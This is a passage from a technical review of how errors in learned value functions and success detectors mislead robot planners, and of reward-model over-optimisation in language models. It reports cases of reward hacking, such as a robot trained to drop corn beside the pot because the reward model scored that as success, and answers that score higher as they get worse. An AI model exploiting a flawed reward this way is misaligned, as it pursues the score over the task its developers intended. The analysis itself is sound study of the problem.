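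They also exclude frames just short of completion when training the success output, because these frames are often visually ambiguous. This avoids contradictory labels, but the success output gets no direct training on the scenes that are easiest to mistake for finished ones.

### Fifty chances to stop too early

A false completion usually does more harm than a missed one because a robot checks many times before the task is finished. Suppose it checks 50 times, with a 2% chance of a false alarm each time. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.98^50, or about 0.36, so the robot stops too early in about 64% of attempts. Getting that below 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per check.

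Missed completions don't build up like this, because the next check can correct them. If each check misses a finished task 20% of the time, the robot needs an average of 0.25 extra checks, and even at 50% it needs only one. This assumes that the robot doesn't undo its finished work while it waits.

Real errors are rarely independent, since two images taken a moment apart look alike. Suppose the detector's errors come in runs of five, so that the 50 checks are equivalent to ten independent ones. The average false-alarm rate is still 2%, but the chance of a false stop is now 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%. In the extreme case, the detector is wrong at every check in 2% of attempts and always right in the others, so the chance of a false stop is 2%. For the same average error rate, correlation makes false stops rarer but also harder to detect, because checking the same scene again gives the same wrong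 answer.

The error rate is also unlikely to stay constant during an attempt. Suppose the first 45 checks are always right and the last five each have a 20% chance of a false alarm. The average error rate is again 2%, but if the errors are independent, the chance of a false stop is 67%, and every false stop happens in the last five checks, when the task is almost done.

### Injecting errors into a success detector

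*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested what such errors do to a robot system with two levels. A vision-language model looks at the scene and issues a short command, such as "put the banana in the bowl", and a second model moves the arms. The system needs a rule for when the first model should look again and issue the next command. Hu and colleagues compared three rules in a simulator, using five tasks per category, 200 trials per task and two minutes per trial.

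| When the planner takes over again | Short tasks | Long tasks | Tasks with indirect instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After a fixed 8 seconds | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| When a detector reports success | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |
| After a time that the planner predicted | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |

The detector helped on the long tasks and on those with indirect instructions. It also had more information than a detector usually would, because Hu and colleagues gave it the simulator's own data about the scene.

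Hu and colleagues then corrupted the detector's answers at random, with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%. In one set of runs they added false positives, where the detector reports an unfinished command as done, and in another they added false negatives, where it misses a finished one. At 10%, performance rose slightly. As the rate increased to 30% and 50%, false positives reduced success drastically, while false negatives reduced it moderately. Hu and colleagues think false positives do more harm because they make the planner move on to a new command before the current one is finished.

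A false positive in this system doesn't end the attempt. The planner gets a new image and can repeat the command if the banana is still on the table. This would explain why a 10% false-positive rate was harmless even though, by the calculation above, it would cut short 57% of commands if the detector checked eight times during each one. The fixed-timer results support this explanation. The timer also interrupts unfinished commands, but it doesn't report them as complete, and shorter intervals generally improved performance. Early interruption seems to do little harm by itself, so most of the damage probably comes from the false report.

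Hu and colleagues introduced false negatives independently at each check, so a detector that missed a completion still had a good chance of noticing it at the next check. They caution that a real detector may keep missing the same completion for a long time, leaving the robot on a finished command until time runs out. In their tests of the timer, overly long intervals caused such timeouts on tasks with several steps.

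The random errors may also make false positives look less harmful than they are. A random false positive can occur at any point in a command, including when the banana is plainly still on the table and the planner can recognize this from the image. A real detector is more likely to be wrong when the banana rests against the rim of the bowl. The planner, which is also a vision-language model, may misread that image in the same way.

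### Robometer and RoboReward on a real robot

Liang and colleagues used two learned detectors to end a robot arm's attempts as it practised with reinforcement learning. Robometer ended an attempt as a success when its estimated probability of success for the latest frame exceeded 0.6. RoboReward, a model from another team that scores attempts from 1 to 5, did so at a score of 5. Attempts with no detected success ended after 240 steps.

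In the first task, the robot had to take a bowl from a dish rack and put it on the table. RoboReward produced 45 false positives and 6 true ones, so 88% of its positives were false. It often gave the top score when the robot was handling an object other than the bowl. Robometer produced 18 true positives and no false ones. The robot's success rate, measured over 20 trials, rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward.

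The second task had two stages, putting a corn cob in a pot and then putting the lid on. Training with RoboReward left success at 20%, compared with 70% for Robometer. The robot tended to drop the corn near the pot instead of in it, and RoboReward often scored this as 5, which started the second stage with the corn outside the pot. Each step carried a penalty of two points in the first stage but only one in the second, before the model's progress score was added. The robot could therefore get more reward by dropping the corn in the wrong place, and by the end of training it was dropping it in various parts of the dish rack.

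The comparison comes from Robometer's own developers, and the counts don't show each detector's error rate per check. Each detector guided a different training run, so the two presumably judged different attempts. RoboReward was also trained with one score per whole attempt, and Liang and colleagues describe it as designed mainly for a reward at the end. Deciding when to stop is a more demanding use. They used the smaller of two RoboReward models on the robot. On RoboReward's own benchmark, the larger model had an average error of 0.67 points, compared with 0.85 for the smaller one and 0.75 for a version of Robometer trained on RoboReward's data.

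Robometer also misses failures. In another test by its developers, on 100 recorded attempts at seven tasks, it flagged an average of 77% of the failures and passed 70% of the successes. RoboReward flagged 69% and passed 63%. GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model, passed every success but flagged only 20% of the failures. In *FailBench*, however, models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than the models they had started from, and worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. It is therefore unclear whether specialized training carries over to new robots and tasks.

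*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports better figures for a more recent detector, with a balanced accuracy of 95.2% and an AUROC of 0.993 on 268 attempts left out of training, all with one model of robot arm. Chen developed the detector and ran the test, so others still need to confirm the result. The detector also judged each recorded attempt only once. If it checked each attempt 50 times before the task was finished, with an independent 4.8% chance of a false alarm each time, it would stop 91% of attempts too early. The real false-alarm rate may be much lower early in an attempt, when the task is clearly unfinished, but a test on whole recordings can't measure this.

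### Stopping and ranking

Wrongly judging a task finished can also harm a planner that never stops early. The open-loop search that Sun and colleagues published for Uni-Plan always runs to a fixed length. The estimate of zero remaining steps for the table with the misplaced green star therefore didn't end the search, but it made a bad plan rank first.

A state with an estimate of zero always ranks first or ties for first in such a ranking, because no estimate is lower. Suppose one of the final plans leaves the star out of place and another puts every block where it belongs. If the value function gives both an estimate of zero, the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. If it gives the unfinished table an estimate of zero and the finished table an estimate of 1, the program chooses the wrong plan.

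If the false zero appears earlier in the search, the search can still correct the plan by adding another action. If the model proposes moving the star, the plan ends with a table that really is finished. The error does lasting damage if the model doesn't propose that move, or if plans with false zeros fill the beam and push out a better one. A stopping rule would end the search before the missing move could be added.

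Ranking plans and deciding when to stop also require different things of a score. Suppose a progress estimate is 0.1 too high for every state. A planner that ranks plans still chooses the same one, but a robot that stops when the estimate reaches 0.95 stops at a true progress of 0.85. Zhang and colleagues point out that a score can be good at picking the best of several attempts without having any absolute meaning, so doing well on a ranking test isn't evidence that a robot can use the score to decide when to stop.

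### Checks, and the delay each one adds

The simplest protection is a stricter threshold. Raising Robometer's from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, would prevent some false stops, but the robot would also recognise some real completions later or not at all. RoboReward's threshold can't be raised because it is already 5, the highest score. A stricter threshold also helps only if unfinished scenes score lower than finished ones, so it can't help if the model gives the same score to corn in the pot and corn beside it.

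Another option is to stop only after several positive checks in a row. The table shows the calculated effect over 50 checks, assuming that each check has a 2% false-alarm rate and a 10% chance of missing a completion. The last column also assumes that misses are independent.

| Positive checks needed | False stops, independent errors | False stops, errors in runs of five | Average checks needed after the task is done |
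| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 64% | 18% | 1.1 |
| Two in a row | 2% | 18% | 2.3 |
| Three in a row | 0.04% | 18% | 3.7 |

Requiring a second positive check removes nearly all the false stops if errors are independent, and adds a little over one check to the delay, but it removes none if errors come in runs of five. The extra check has to use new evidence, such as a view from another camera or an image taken after the arm has moved aside. RoboJev, for example, can use final frames from additional cameras where they exist. Using a different model for the extra check may also help if it doesn't share the first model's bias towards success.

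The time this takes depends on the model and the interval between checks. RoboJev takes a median of 0.26 seconds per judgement on an H100 graphics processor, excluding video preparation. At that rate, fifty judgements would take 13 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a small, fast model for frequent checks and calling a larger one only at important transitions or when the small one is uncertain. A robot could then call the larger model only when the robot is about to stop.

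A planner that scores imagined images also needs to check a real one, because the dynamics model may have predicted a success that won't happen. An agent that executes a whole plan open loop could take one photograph at the end, compare it with the goal and plan again if something is missing. This adds only a single check when the plan has worked, and another round of planning and acting when the agent would otherwise have failed. Uni-Plan's closed-loop version already takes a new image after every few actions, but it scores the next set of plans with the same value function. If that function misjudges the green star in an imagined image, it may well misjudge it in a photograph too.

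Testing each part of the goal separately focuses the model on small details. Hu and colleagues use a version of this, instructing their detector to work out the criteria for success and answer "yes" only if all of them hold. For instance, an object counts as picked up only if it touches the gripper and doesn't touch the table. The model can also answer "uncertain", in which case the robot can continue. Zhang and colleagues likewise want benchmarks to test whether a model can recognise when the images don't show whether the task is finished, because a model that always gives a confident score can be unsafe.

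If each block has its own test and seven of eight blocks are in place, only the eighth block's test can prevent a false stop, so the false-alarm rate is at least roughly that of a single test. If two blocks are out of place, both of their tests would have to wrongly accept them, which happens only 0.04% of the time when the errors are independent and each has a 2% chance. Separate tests also make missed completions more common. If each of eight tests wrongly rejects a correctly placed block 2% of the time, the robot misses a finished table at 15% of its checks. At RoboJev's speed, the model would take about two seconds to answer eight questions one after another.

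Hu and colleagues had contact data from the simulator to answer such questions. A camera often can't show whether a gripper touches an object, and the models in *FailBench* did worst on contact. On a real robot, Hu and colleagues used a detector without contact data. Over five trials, their full system put 12 of 15 pieces of fruit on the right plates, compared with 9 for the basic system, which used a fixed timer. These results can't show how much the detector contributed, because the difference is small and the two systems also differed in other ways.

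## What do greedy and search-based planners do with a wrong value?

A wrong value does harm only when it changes which action or plan ranks first. How easily that happens depends on the planner. A greedy planner compares a few neighbouring states, while CEM can compare thousands of predicted outcomes before every decision.

### Greedy choice, with and without a way back

A greedy planner uses only the order of the neighbours' values, so only errors that differ between neighbours can affect its choice. On a grid where the agent moves up, down, left or right and can undo every move, each neighbouring cell is either one step nearer to the goal or one step further away, so the true distances from a right and a wrong neighbour differ by 2 steps. Suppose the estimated distances have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 steps. The difference between two such errors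 has a standard deviation of 2√2 ≈ 2.83 steps, so a wrong neighbour gets a lower estimate than the right one with probability Φ(−2/2.83), or 24%. With one right neighbour and three wrong ones, the agent chooses a wrong neighbour 45% of the time.

An agent that gets each two-way choice right with probability 0.76 gets ten in a row right about 6% of the time (0.76^10). If it can't undo a wrong step, this is also its chance of reaching a goal ten steps away. If it can walk back, and its errors are independent from one visit to the next, it always reaches the goal and needs about 19 moves on average, because each move brings it an average of 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52 steps closer.

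But a trained network gives the same state the same estimate every time, so the agent can step back and forth between two cells forever, as in the corridor that runs past the goal. LRTA* gets out of such loops by raising its estimates. Its guarantee of reaching the goal doesn't cover mazes with traps, though, because it holds only on maps that Bulitko calls "safely explorable", where the goal stays reachable from every state the agent can get to.

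### How a beam loses the right plan

Beam search tolerates some ranking errors because the right partial plan only has to be among the B best plans, which the search keeps after each round. But it has to stay among them in every round. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each round, it survives ten rounds about 35% of the time. A single estimate that makes one of its steps look too far from the goal can remove it permanently.

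An overrated dead end can also push the right plan out of the beam when one plan that enters it branches into several that all score well. Suppose the beam keeps two plans, and a ledge leads down into a pocket of two free cells surrounded by traps. The value function rates these cells as 3 and 2 steps from the goal.

| Round | Estimates for plans in the pocket | Estimates for plans on the open route | Plans kept |
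| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 5, 7 | One in the pocket, one on the open route |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 4, 6 | Two in the pocket |
| 3 | 2, 3 | None left | Two in the pocket |

In round 2, one plan moves to the other free cell and another pushes against the ledge without moving. Both get better estimates than the open route, even though the open route's estimates are exactly right. A wider beam may only delay the loss of the open route, because plans that go back and forth in the pocket all score well. Merging plans that end in the same state would limit the pocket to two places in the beam, but a planner that works with generated images may not detect that two images show the same state.

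A wider beam raised Uni-Plan's success at rearranging blocks, which fits this account, but Sun and colleagues did not record which plans the narrower beam dropped.

### How CEM concentrates on an error

CEM commonly samples 300 action sequences per round and keeps the best ten. Suppose an error in the score makes 1% of the initial sequences look better than all the others. There is a 95% chance that the first round samples at least one of these, and on average they will make up three of the ten kept sequences. Refitting then moves the distribution towards those three and narrows it, so the next round samples more sequences like them. After a few rounds, nearly every sample is a variation on the wrongly scored sequences, and the remaining rounds refine those sequences.

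CEM can find a value error that covers many action sequences more easily than a correct plan that needs exact timing, because the correct plan may be much rarer. If one initial sequence in 10,000 works, the first round contains a working one only 3% of the time. Later rounds find it only if sequences near it also score well, because CEM narrows its sampling distribution around the sequences that scored best at first.

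Refitting can produce a plan that was not among the samples. If half of the kept sequences pass a table on the left and half on the right, their mean runs into the table.

### When looking further ahead helps

A longer lookahead lets the planner simulate some outcomes that the value function would otherwise have to predict. At the ledge, a planner that looks one step ahead has to rely on the value estimate for the enclosed cell below, while one that looks two steps ahead finds that every move from that cell ends in a trap. The value function then only has to recognise a trap visible in the image, which is easier than recognising that a free cell has no way out. This works only if the dynamics model predicts the fall.

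Ren, Salamatian and colleagues (2026), in *V-VLAPS*, tested what a learned value adds when the simulation is exact. They used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible action sequences and returns most often to the branches that look promising. Octo, a robot model, proposes the actions, and the LIBERO simulator computes their outcomes. A small network, trained on 7,830 to 18,792 examples per task suite, estimates the values. The search accepts a plan as successful only if it succeeds in the simulator, so a wrong value can waste search time but can't cause the search to accept a failed plan.

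With 600 seconds of search per attempt, the planner succeeded in 87.4% of 500 attempts, both with and without the learned value. With 1,800 seconds, it succeeded in 91.6% with the value and 88.4% without, a difference that could still be due to chance. On three hard tasks, 13 of the 15 failures at the 600-second limit came before the robot had carried out any action. The value estimates for the branches all lay between −0.01 and 0.02, so they hardly distinguished better branches from worse ones.

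Ren and colleagues attribute these tiny values to the distance from completion, and expect the value to be more useful once the search gets deeper. Distance alone can't explain them, because with a discount of 0.99, a guaranteed success 100 decisions away would still have a value of 0.37. The network more likely learned that Octo rarely succeeds from such states. In the raw data for that suite, 93% of the examples had a value of zero.

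### Lookahead pathology

Looking further ahead can also make decisions worse. In a maze where the agent can undo every move, a plan of H perfect moves ends H steps nearer to the goal, while a plan with a wrong first move followed by perfect ones ends H − 2 steps nearer. The gap stays at 2 steps however far the planner looks, but the planner scores more states as it looks further. On an open grid, 5 cells lie within one move of the agent and 221 within ten. Each extra cell is another chance for the value function to greatly underestimate the distance to the goal.

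Searching deeper can lead to worse decisions, an effect called lookahead pathology that researchers first found in two-player games around 1980. In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, Nau describes many game trees on which deeper search consistently leads to worse moves. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) examined which conditions matter most. According to a summary in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022), the effect is strongest when there are many possible moves, nearby positions differ greatly in value, and the evaluation has few distinct outputs. A learned step count can have few outputs. In Uni-Plan's block task, the count may never exceed 10, so many plans will tie.

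An agent without an opponent can have the same problem. Bulitko, Li and colleagues (2003) showed in *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* that it can occur even when the estimates never exceed the true distance to the goal and never differ between neighbouring states by more than the distance between them.

Luštrek and Bulitko, in *Thinking Too Much*, measured how often searching deeper gives worse results in 1,000 route-finding problems on five maps from a computer game. Their agent searched between 1 and 10 moves ahead, walked to the most promising cell at the edge of the search, and searched again. In 92.8% of the problems, at least one of the nine increases in depth made the route longer, though this is a lenient criterion. When they tested positions on the maps separately, only 3.9% had a depth at which looking one move further replaced a best move with a worse one.

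One explanation Luštrek and Bulitko give is that the estimates ignored walls, so they were never too high, and the lowest was likely to be among the most wrong. To test this, they gave the agent estimates that were too high by exactly as much as the originals had been too low. The routes became 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter and were nearly optimal. The share of problems with any pathology fell only to 86.2%, and the share with four or more bad increases rose from 18% to 55%, although each increase can't have added much to routes that were nearly optimal. Building such estimates requires knowing the true distances, but the test suggests that a planner that picks the lowest estimate does much worse with estimates that are too low than with ones that are too high.

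Even so, deep search is a reasonable choice on average. Korf observed that looking further ahead shortened LRTA*'s routes but required more computation per move, and *Learning in Real-Time Search* (2011) reports that the reduction in route length grows with the size of the problem.

### Passing values back up the tree

After scoring the end states, a tree search has to combine the scores into one value for each first action. Taking the highest score is correct when the scores are exact, because the agent can steer towards that end state, but otherwise one overrated end state sets the value of a whole branch. UCT, the most common form of MCTS, instead averages the outcomes found below each branch.

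The following made-up example has three branches with ten end states each. The numbers are estimated steps to the goal, and only the 1 in the top row is wrong.

| Branch | Estimates at the ten end states | Lowest | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains an overrated dead end | One 1, nine 10s | 1 | 9.1 |
| Open floor | Ten 6s | 6 | 6 |
| Contains a narrow doorway | One 2, nine 20s | 2 | 18.2 |

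A planner that takes the lowest estimate heads for the dead end. One that averages the estimates heads for the open floor instead, but misses the doorway, which is the shortest route. UCT reduces this problem by visiting promising branches more often, so their averages move towards the best outcome. In the limit it finds the best action, but in the worst case the time it needs grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

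Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for lookahead pathology, in which more search leads to worse choices, in UCT. They used artificial two-player games in which every position is won or lost. In the harshest version, a player in a won position has only one move that keeps it won. They prove that the pathology can occur in this version even when every position is evaluated perfectly. Deep in the tree, the positions that follow a good move and a bad one contain nearly the same mix of wins and losses, so the average values of the two moves approach each other. The proof assumes an exploration setting so high that the search spreads almost evenly over all moves, but their experiments suggest that the effect occurs in a range of these games.

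*Product Propagation* (Kaindl, Horacek and Scheucher, 2017) compares two other rules. Minimaxing, the two-player version of taking the best, treats the estimates as true values, while product propagation treats them as independent probabilities. Under independence, a single agent with ten options that each have a 10% chance of working has a 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65% chance that at least one works. But if all ten lead through the same closed door, they fail together, so the independence assumption is wrong for the kind of obstacle that misleads a value function.

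### A known solution as a test

A planner can fail because it overlooked a better plan or because it ranked that plan too low. To tell which happened, *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the planner's own score to evaluate a plan known to work. If this plan scores better than everything the planner tried, the problem is a search failure, because the planner would have chosen the working plan if it had sampled it. Otherwise it is a scoring failure.

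The planner searches with the cross-entropy method (CEM) and scores plans by latent distance to the goal, not with a trained value function. In most tasks, the score also includes a small term for the robot's own position. The goal in most tasks is the last frame of a short demonstration clip, usually 30 steps long, so the clip's actions are a known way to reach it.

On 64 PushT tasks with the world model DINO-WM, the CEM planner failed 20 times. In 17 of these failures, the known solution scored better than all 900 candidates that Jia and colleagues had recorded. When they ran the candidates in the simulator, they found successful ones only in the other three failures, so better scoring could have helped little without better candidates.

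The test was then run in four simulated environments. These included Wall, where an agent has to cross a wall through its only door, and Metaworld and RoboCasa, which are robot-arm tasks.

| Environment | World model | Failures | Search failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PushT, official test episodes | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| PushT, official test episodes | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
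| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 | 0 |

An agent stuck behind a wall is not enough evidence that its value function is wrong. In Wall, the agent often stayed on its own side of the wall, as it would if a value function led it into a blocked path. But in 19 of the 25 failures, the route through the door had the better score and CEM had not found it.

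On Metaworld, the problem labeled a "scoring failure" is a fault in the dynamics model. When Jia and colleagues scored the images that the simulator produced, the score separated successful plans from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.94. On the images that DINO-WM predicted for the same plans, the AUROC was 0.54, close to chance. The known solution ends at the goal, at a distance of zero, but DINO-WM predicted a distance of 0.58 for it and only 0.32 for the plans that CEM chose.

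More search did little to make up for a wrong value. With four times as many samples, CEM found plans with better predicted scores on 108 of 112 Metaworld tasks, but these improvements were almost uncorrelated with changes in the real outcomes (rank correlations of −0.10 for DINO-WM and −0.02 for JEPA-WM). On PushT the correlations were 0.51 and 0.24. With DINO-WM, success rose from 62 to 70 of 96 episodes on PushT but fell from 45 to 43 of 112 tasks on Metaworld. JEPA-WM's success on Metaworld did rise, from 27 to 34 tasks, though this could be chance. Searching less did not help either. In a smaller test with a tenth of the usual samples, CEM still found a plan in every failure that the model scored at least as highly as the known solution.

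The kind of failure can change even when the tasks stay the same. Jia and colleagues made the PushT models less accurate by storing their numbers with fewer bits. With DINO-WM, the share of scoring failures rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits.

### Averaging demonstrations without the model

Jia and colleagues used the diagnosis to predict how stored demonstrations would help most. For each task, they retrieved clips in which the robot's own position matched its current position at the start and the goal at the end. One method puts these clips into CEM's first round and uses the model from then on. The other averages the actions of the 30 closest clips and executes the result without using the model.

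| Environment | Tasks | CEM starting from the clips | Average of 30 clips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PushT | 96 | 80 and 79 | 44 |
| Wall | 64 | 59 | 3 |
| Metaworld, new tasks | 168 | 100 and 102 | 127 |
| RoboCasa | 90 | 77 and 77 | 88 |

Where the CEM column has two numbers, there is one for each world model. As predicted, averaging did worse where most failures were search failures and better where most were scoring failures.

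In 95% of the Metaworld tasks, at least one of the 30 clips worked. Choosing the best-rated clip solved 84 tasks (50%) with DINO-WM and 87 (52%) with JEPA-WM, compared with 45% for choosing a clip at random. Applying the same score to real outcomes would have solved 80%.

Averaging clips can work better than choosing one if each clip equals a correct plan plus an offset shared by all clips and its own random deviation. If the harm from an error grows with its square, averaging 30 clips leaves the harm from the shared offset unchanged but reduces the harm from the deviations to a thirtieth. Choosing by a meaningless score reduces neither, though a reliable score could do better than the average by finding the clip closest to a correct plan. Averaging has this advantage only when the clips scatter around a single solution. In Wall, different demonstrations pass through the door at different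 times, so their average usually misses it.

The 127 successes depend heavily on the goal position used for retrieval. Without it, averaging solved 13 of the 168 tasks. Much of averaging's lead over CEM came from placing the hand correctly, and when only the object is scored, the difference could be chance. Under that same scoring, averaging still beat using the model to choose one of the same 30 clips. On Metaworld, a policy trained directly on the demonstrations did about as well as averaging.

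The diagnosis explains why a remedy works, which success rates alone don't, but it was less useful for choosing one. Jia and colleagues fixed a rule in advance that compared the share of tasks CEM failed because of scoring with the success rate of averaging. In 960 runs on PushT with models of different precision, following the rule solved 678, while always averaging solved 530 and always starting CEM from the clips solved 517. But trying both methods on a few development tasks and keeping the better one would have led to the same choice in every setting.

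### Value, dynamics model or search?

Researchers disagree about which component causes most failures. Combining the known-solution test with the comparison to real outcomes is one way to find out.

| Does the known solution score better than everything tried? | Does the score rank real outcomes correctly? | Likely fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes or no | Search |
| No | Yes | Dynamics model |
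| No | No | Value function or other score |

A planning failure can come from both a wrong score and an inadequate search. A larger search may still miss the solution, and a planner whose score is wrong may also have failed to find good plans.

Sun and colleagues mainly blame the dynamics model, based on success rates with different models and search widths. Singh blames the score, because replacing only the score was enough to reach nearly all the distant goals in TwoRoom. Liu and colleagues improved results more by giving the planner a nearer target than by giving it perfect predictions, which also points to the score. Jia and colleagues cite evidence that search can also be at fault. In *IMWM*, a 2026 paper, CEM with a limited number of samples failed even with perfect dynamics.

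Much of the disagreement comes from how far away the goals were. Singh and Liu and colleagues used goals 100 or more steps away, farther than any of the planner's plans could reach. The score therefore has to include an estimate of the remaining route, and latent distance is a poor estimate. In the short tasks of Jia and colleagues, a plan can reach the goal, so the score only has to show whether it did. When Jia and colleagues set Metaworld's goals 100 steps away, as its official protocol does, the first 30 steps of the expert's solution did not score better than CEM's candidates in any of 44 failures.

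The type of failure does not depend on goal distance alone. When PushT goals were 60 steps away instead of 30, 13 of 25 failures with DINO-WM were scoring failures, but 18 of 19 with JEPA-WM were still search failures. The evidence for search failures also comes from two simple two-dimensional tasks.

No comparable test exists for the trained value function in Uni-Plan. It would require a correct plan for each failed task and the real images along that plan. Correct plans are easy to compute for a small maze. In the Language Table example, the value function rated a visibly unfinished table as finished, so at least that failure involved a wrong value, regardless of any errors in the search or the dynamics model.

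### Open loop and closed loop

Closed-loop planning replans from new images but keeps the same value function, so it should help more when the dynamics model is inaccurate than when the value function is.

On Luštrek and Bulitko's game maps, searching after every move, instead of walking to the edge of the searched area before searching again, reduced the share of problems with lookahead pathology from 92.8% to 39.8%. Routes were 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter at search depths above one, but the agent examined up to 4.5 times as many states per problem.

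Jia and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop planning on 65 PushT tasks with DINO-WM. Replanning in closed loop raised CEM's successes only from 47 to 50. When they added demonstration clips to the final candidates, replanning raised successes from 52 to 62. The planner took only 27 steps from the clips in total, spread over 17 tasks, and succeeded in all 17. Replanning helped more when each round also brought in new candidates.

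Replanning often leaves an agent stuck at a local optimum, as in the stalled PushT runs of Liu and colleagues. It can stall an agent even when the values are correct. Suppose the goal is three steps away and the planner looks five steps ahead but scores only the final state. A plan that waits for two steps and then moves scores the same as one that moves immediately. If the planner picks the waiting plan, executes its first action and replans, the same tie recurs, and the agent may never move.

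A new image can help the agent avoid a mistake it can't undo only if the image arrives before the mistake. A planner that carries out three actions between images may avoid a fall at the fourth action, but not at the second.

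## How does this relate to reward-model over-optimisation?

Developers improve language models much as a planner chooses actions. They train a reward model, a network that scores answers, on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Then they select or reinforce the highest-scoring answers. Past a certain point, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation and have measured it more thoroughly than the corresponding errors in planners.

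### Why the winner's score is too high

A plan's score is its true value plus an error. Even if the errors average zero, the highest-scoring plan's score is too high on average, because a plan with a positive error is more likely to come first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and described it in management decisions.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. If w is the winner and b is the truly best plan, then w's score is at least as high as b's, and its true value is no higher. So w's error (its score minus its true value) is at least as large as b's, which averages zero because nobody selected b for its score. The proof doesn't require normally distributed or independent errors.

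The size of the effect depends on the errors. Smith and Winkler calculated that, for equally good candidates with independent, normal errors, the best-rated candidate's score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations with three candidates and 1.54 with ten. The same calculation gives about 2.5 for 100 candidates and 3.2 for 1,000. If a value function's errors have a standard deviation of two steps, the best-rated of 1,000 equally distant states looks more than six steps nearer to the goal than it is.

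In that example, the error does no harm because every choice is equally good. If the candidates differ, the planner can choose wrongly, but the winner's score is also closer to the truth. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three candidates with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing is one standard deviation of the error, the winner's score is too high by 0.54 and the best candidate wins 73% of the time. When the spacing is two standard deviations, the score is too high by 0.21 and the best candidate wins 92% of the time. The overestimate also shrinks when candidates share errors, so it should be smaller among neighbouring cells that a network misjudges in the same way.

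An inflated score does more harm when a method uses its value directly, as stopping rules and temporal-difference updates towards the best next action do. For example, if a cell has four equally good moves and their estimated distances to the goal have independent errors of one step, the update passes on the lowest estimate, which is about one step too low on average.

### Random noise and systematic errors

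Random noise alone doesn't explain why more search can make the result worse. If true values and errors are both normal and equally variable, half of any increase in the score is, on average, a real increase in value, so the planner still gains by searching more.

Results can get worse when the score favours a particular kind of bad outcome. Suppose that the true values of plans follow a standard normal distribution and that the score is exact except for the one plan in 1,000 that ends in a pocket surrounded by traps. Each of these plans has a true value of 0, the average for all plans, but a score of 5, higher than nearly any good plan gets.

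| Plans compared | Excess in the winner's score from random noise alone (standard deviations) | Chance that a pocket is among the plans | Average true value of the winner with the pocket error alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

A planner that compares 100 plans does better than one that compares ten, but one that compares 10,000 does no better than choosing at random. The score is right for 99.9% of plans, so a test on a few hundred random plans would probably miss the errors.

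The tail of the error distribution determines whether rare, large errors decide the outcome. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose true values are standard normal and a plan's score, its true value plus an error, is 10. If the errors are also standard normal, the plan's expected true value is 5. If the errors are heavy-tailed, with a density that falls as 1/x³, the expected true value is only about 0.3, because a huge error is far more likely than a huge true value.

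Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result for errors that are independent of the true values. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, the average true value of the candidates above a threshold falls back to that of a random candidate as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and the true values are unbounded, that average grows without limit. When they tested an existing reward model on 16,000 answers from a language model, its scores looked light-tailed. They caution that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice. It clearly fails for a value function that specifically overrates dead ends.

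A value function's scores are bounded, since an estimate of steps-to-goal can't go below zero and γ^d can't exceed 1. This rules out enormous errors but doesn't protect a planner, because a task wrongly judged complete already gets the best possible score. *Whether or Where?* (2026) covers bounded scores with independent errors. It reports that the tail of the errors determines whether comparing more candidates keeps helping, stops helping or brings the result back to the average of a random candidate. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that heavy tails needn't do harm if good candidates dominate the highest scores.

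### The measured rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the foundational measurement of reward-model over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the large one to measure the result.

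They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model so that it writes answers with higher scores. For each method, they measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from the initial one. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new answers of log(p/q), where p is an answer's probability after optimisation and q its probability before. For best-of-n sampling, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in true reward:

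Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

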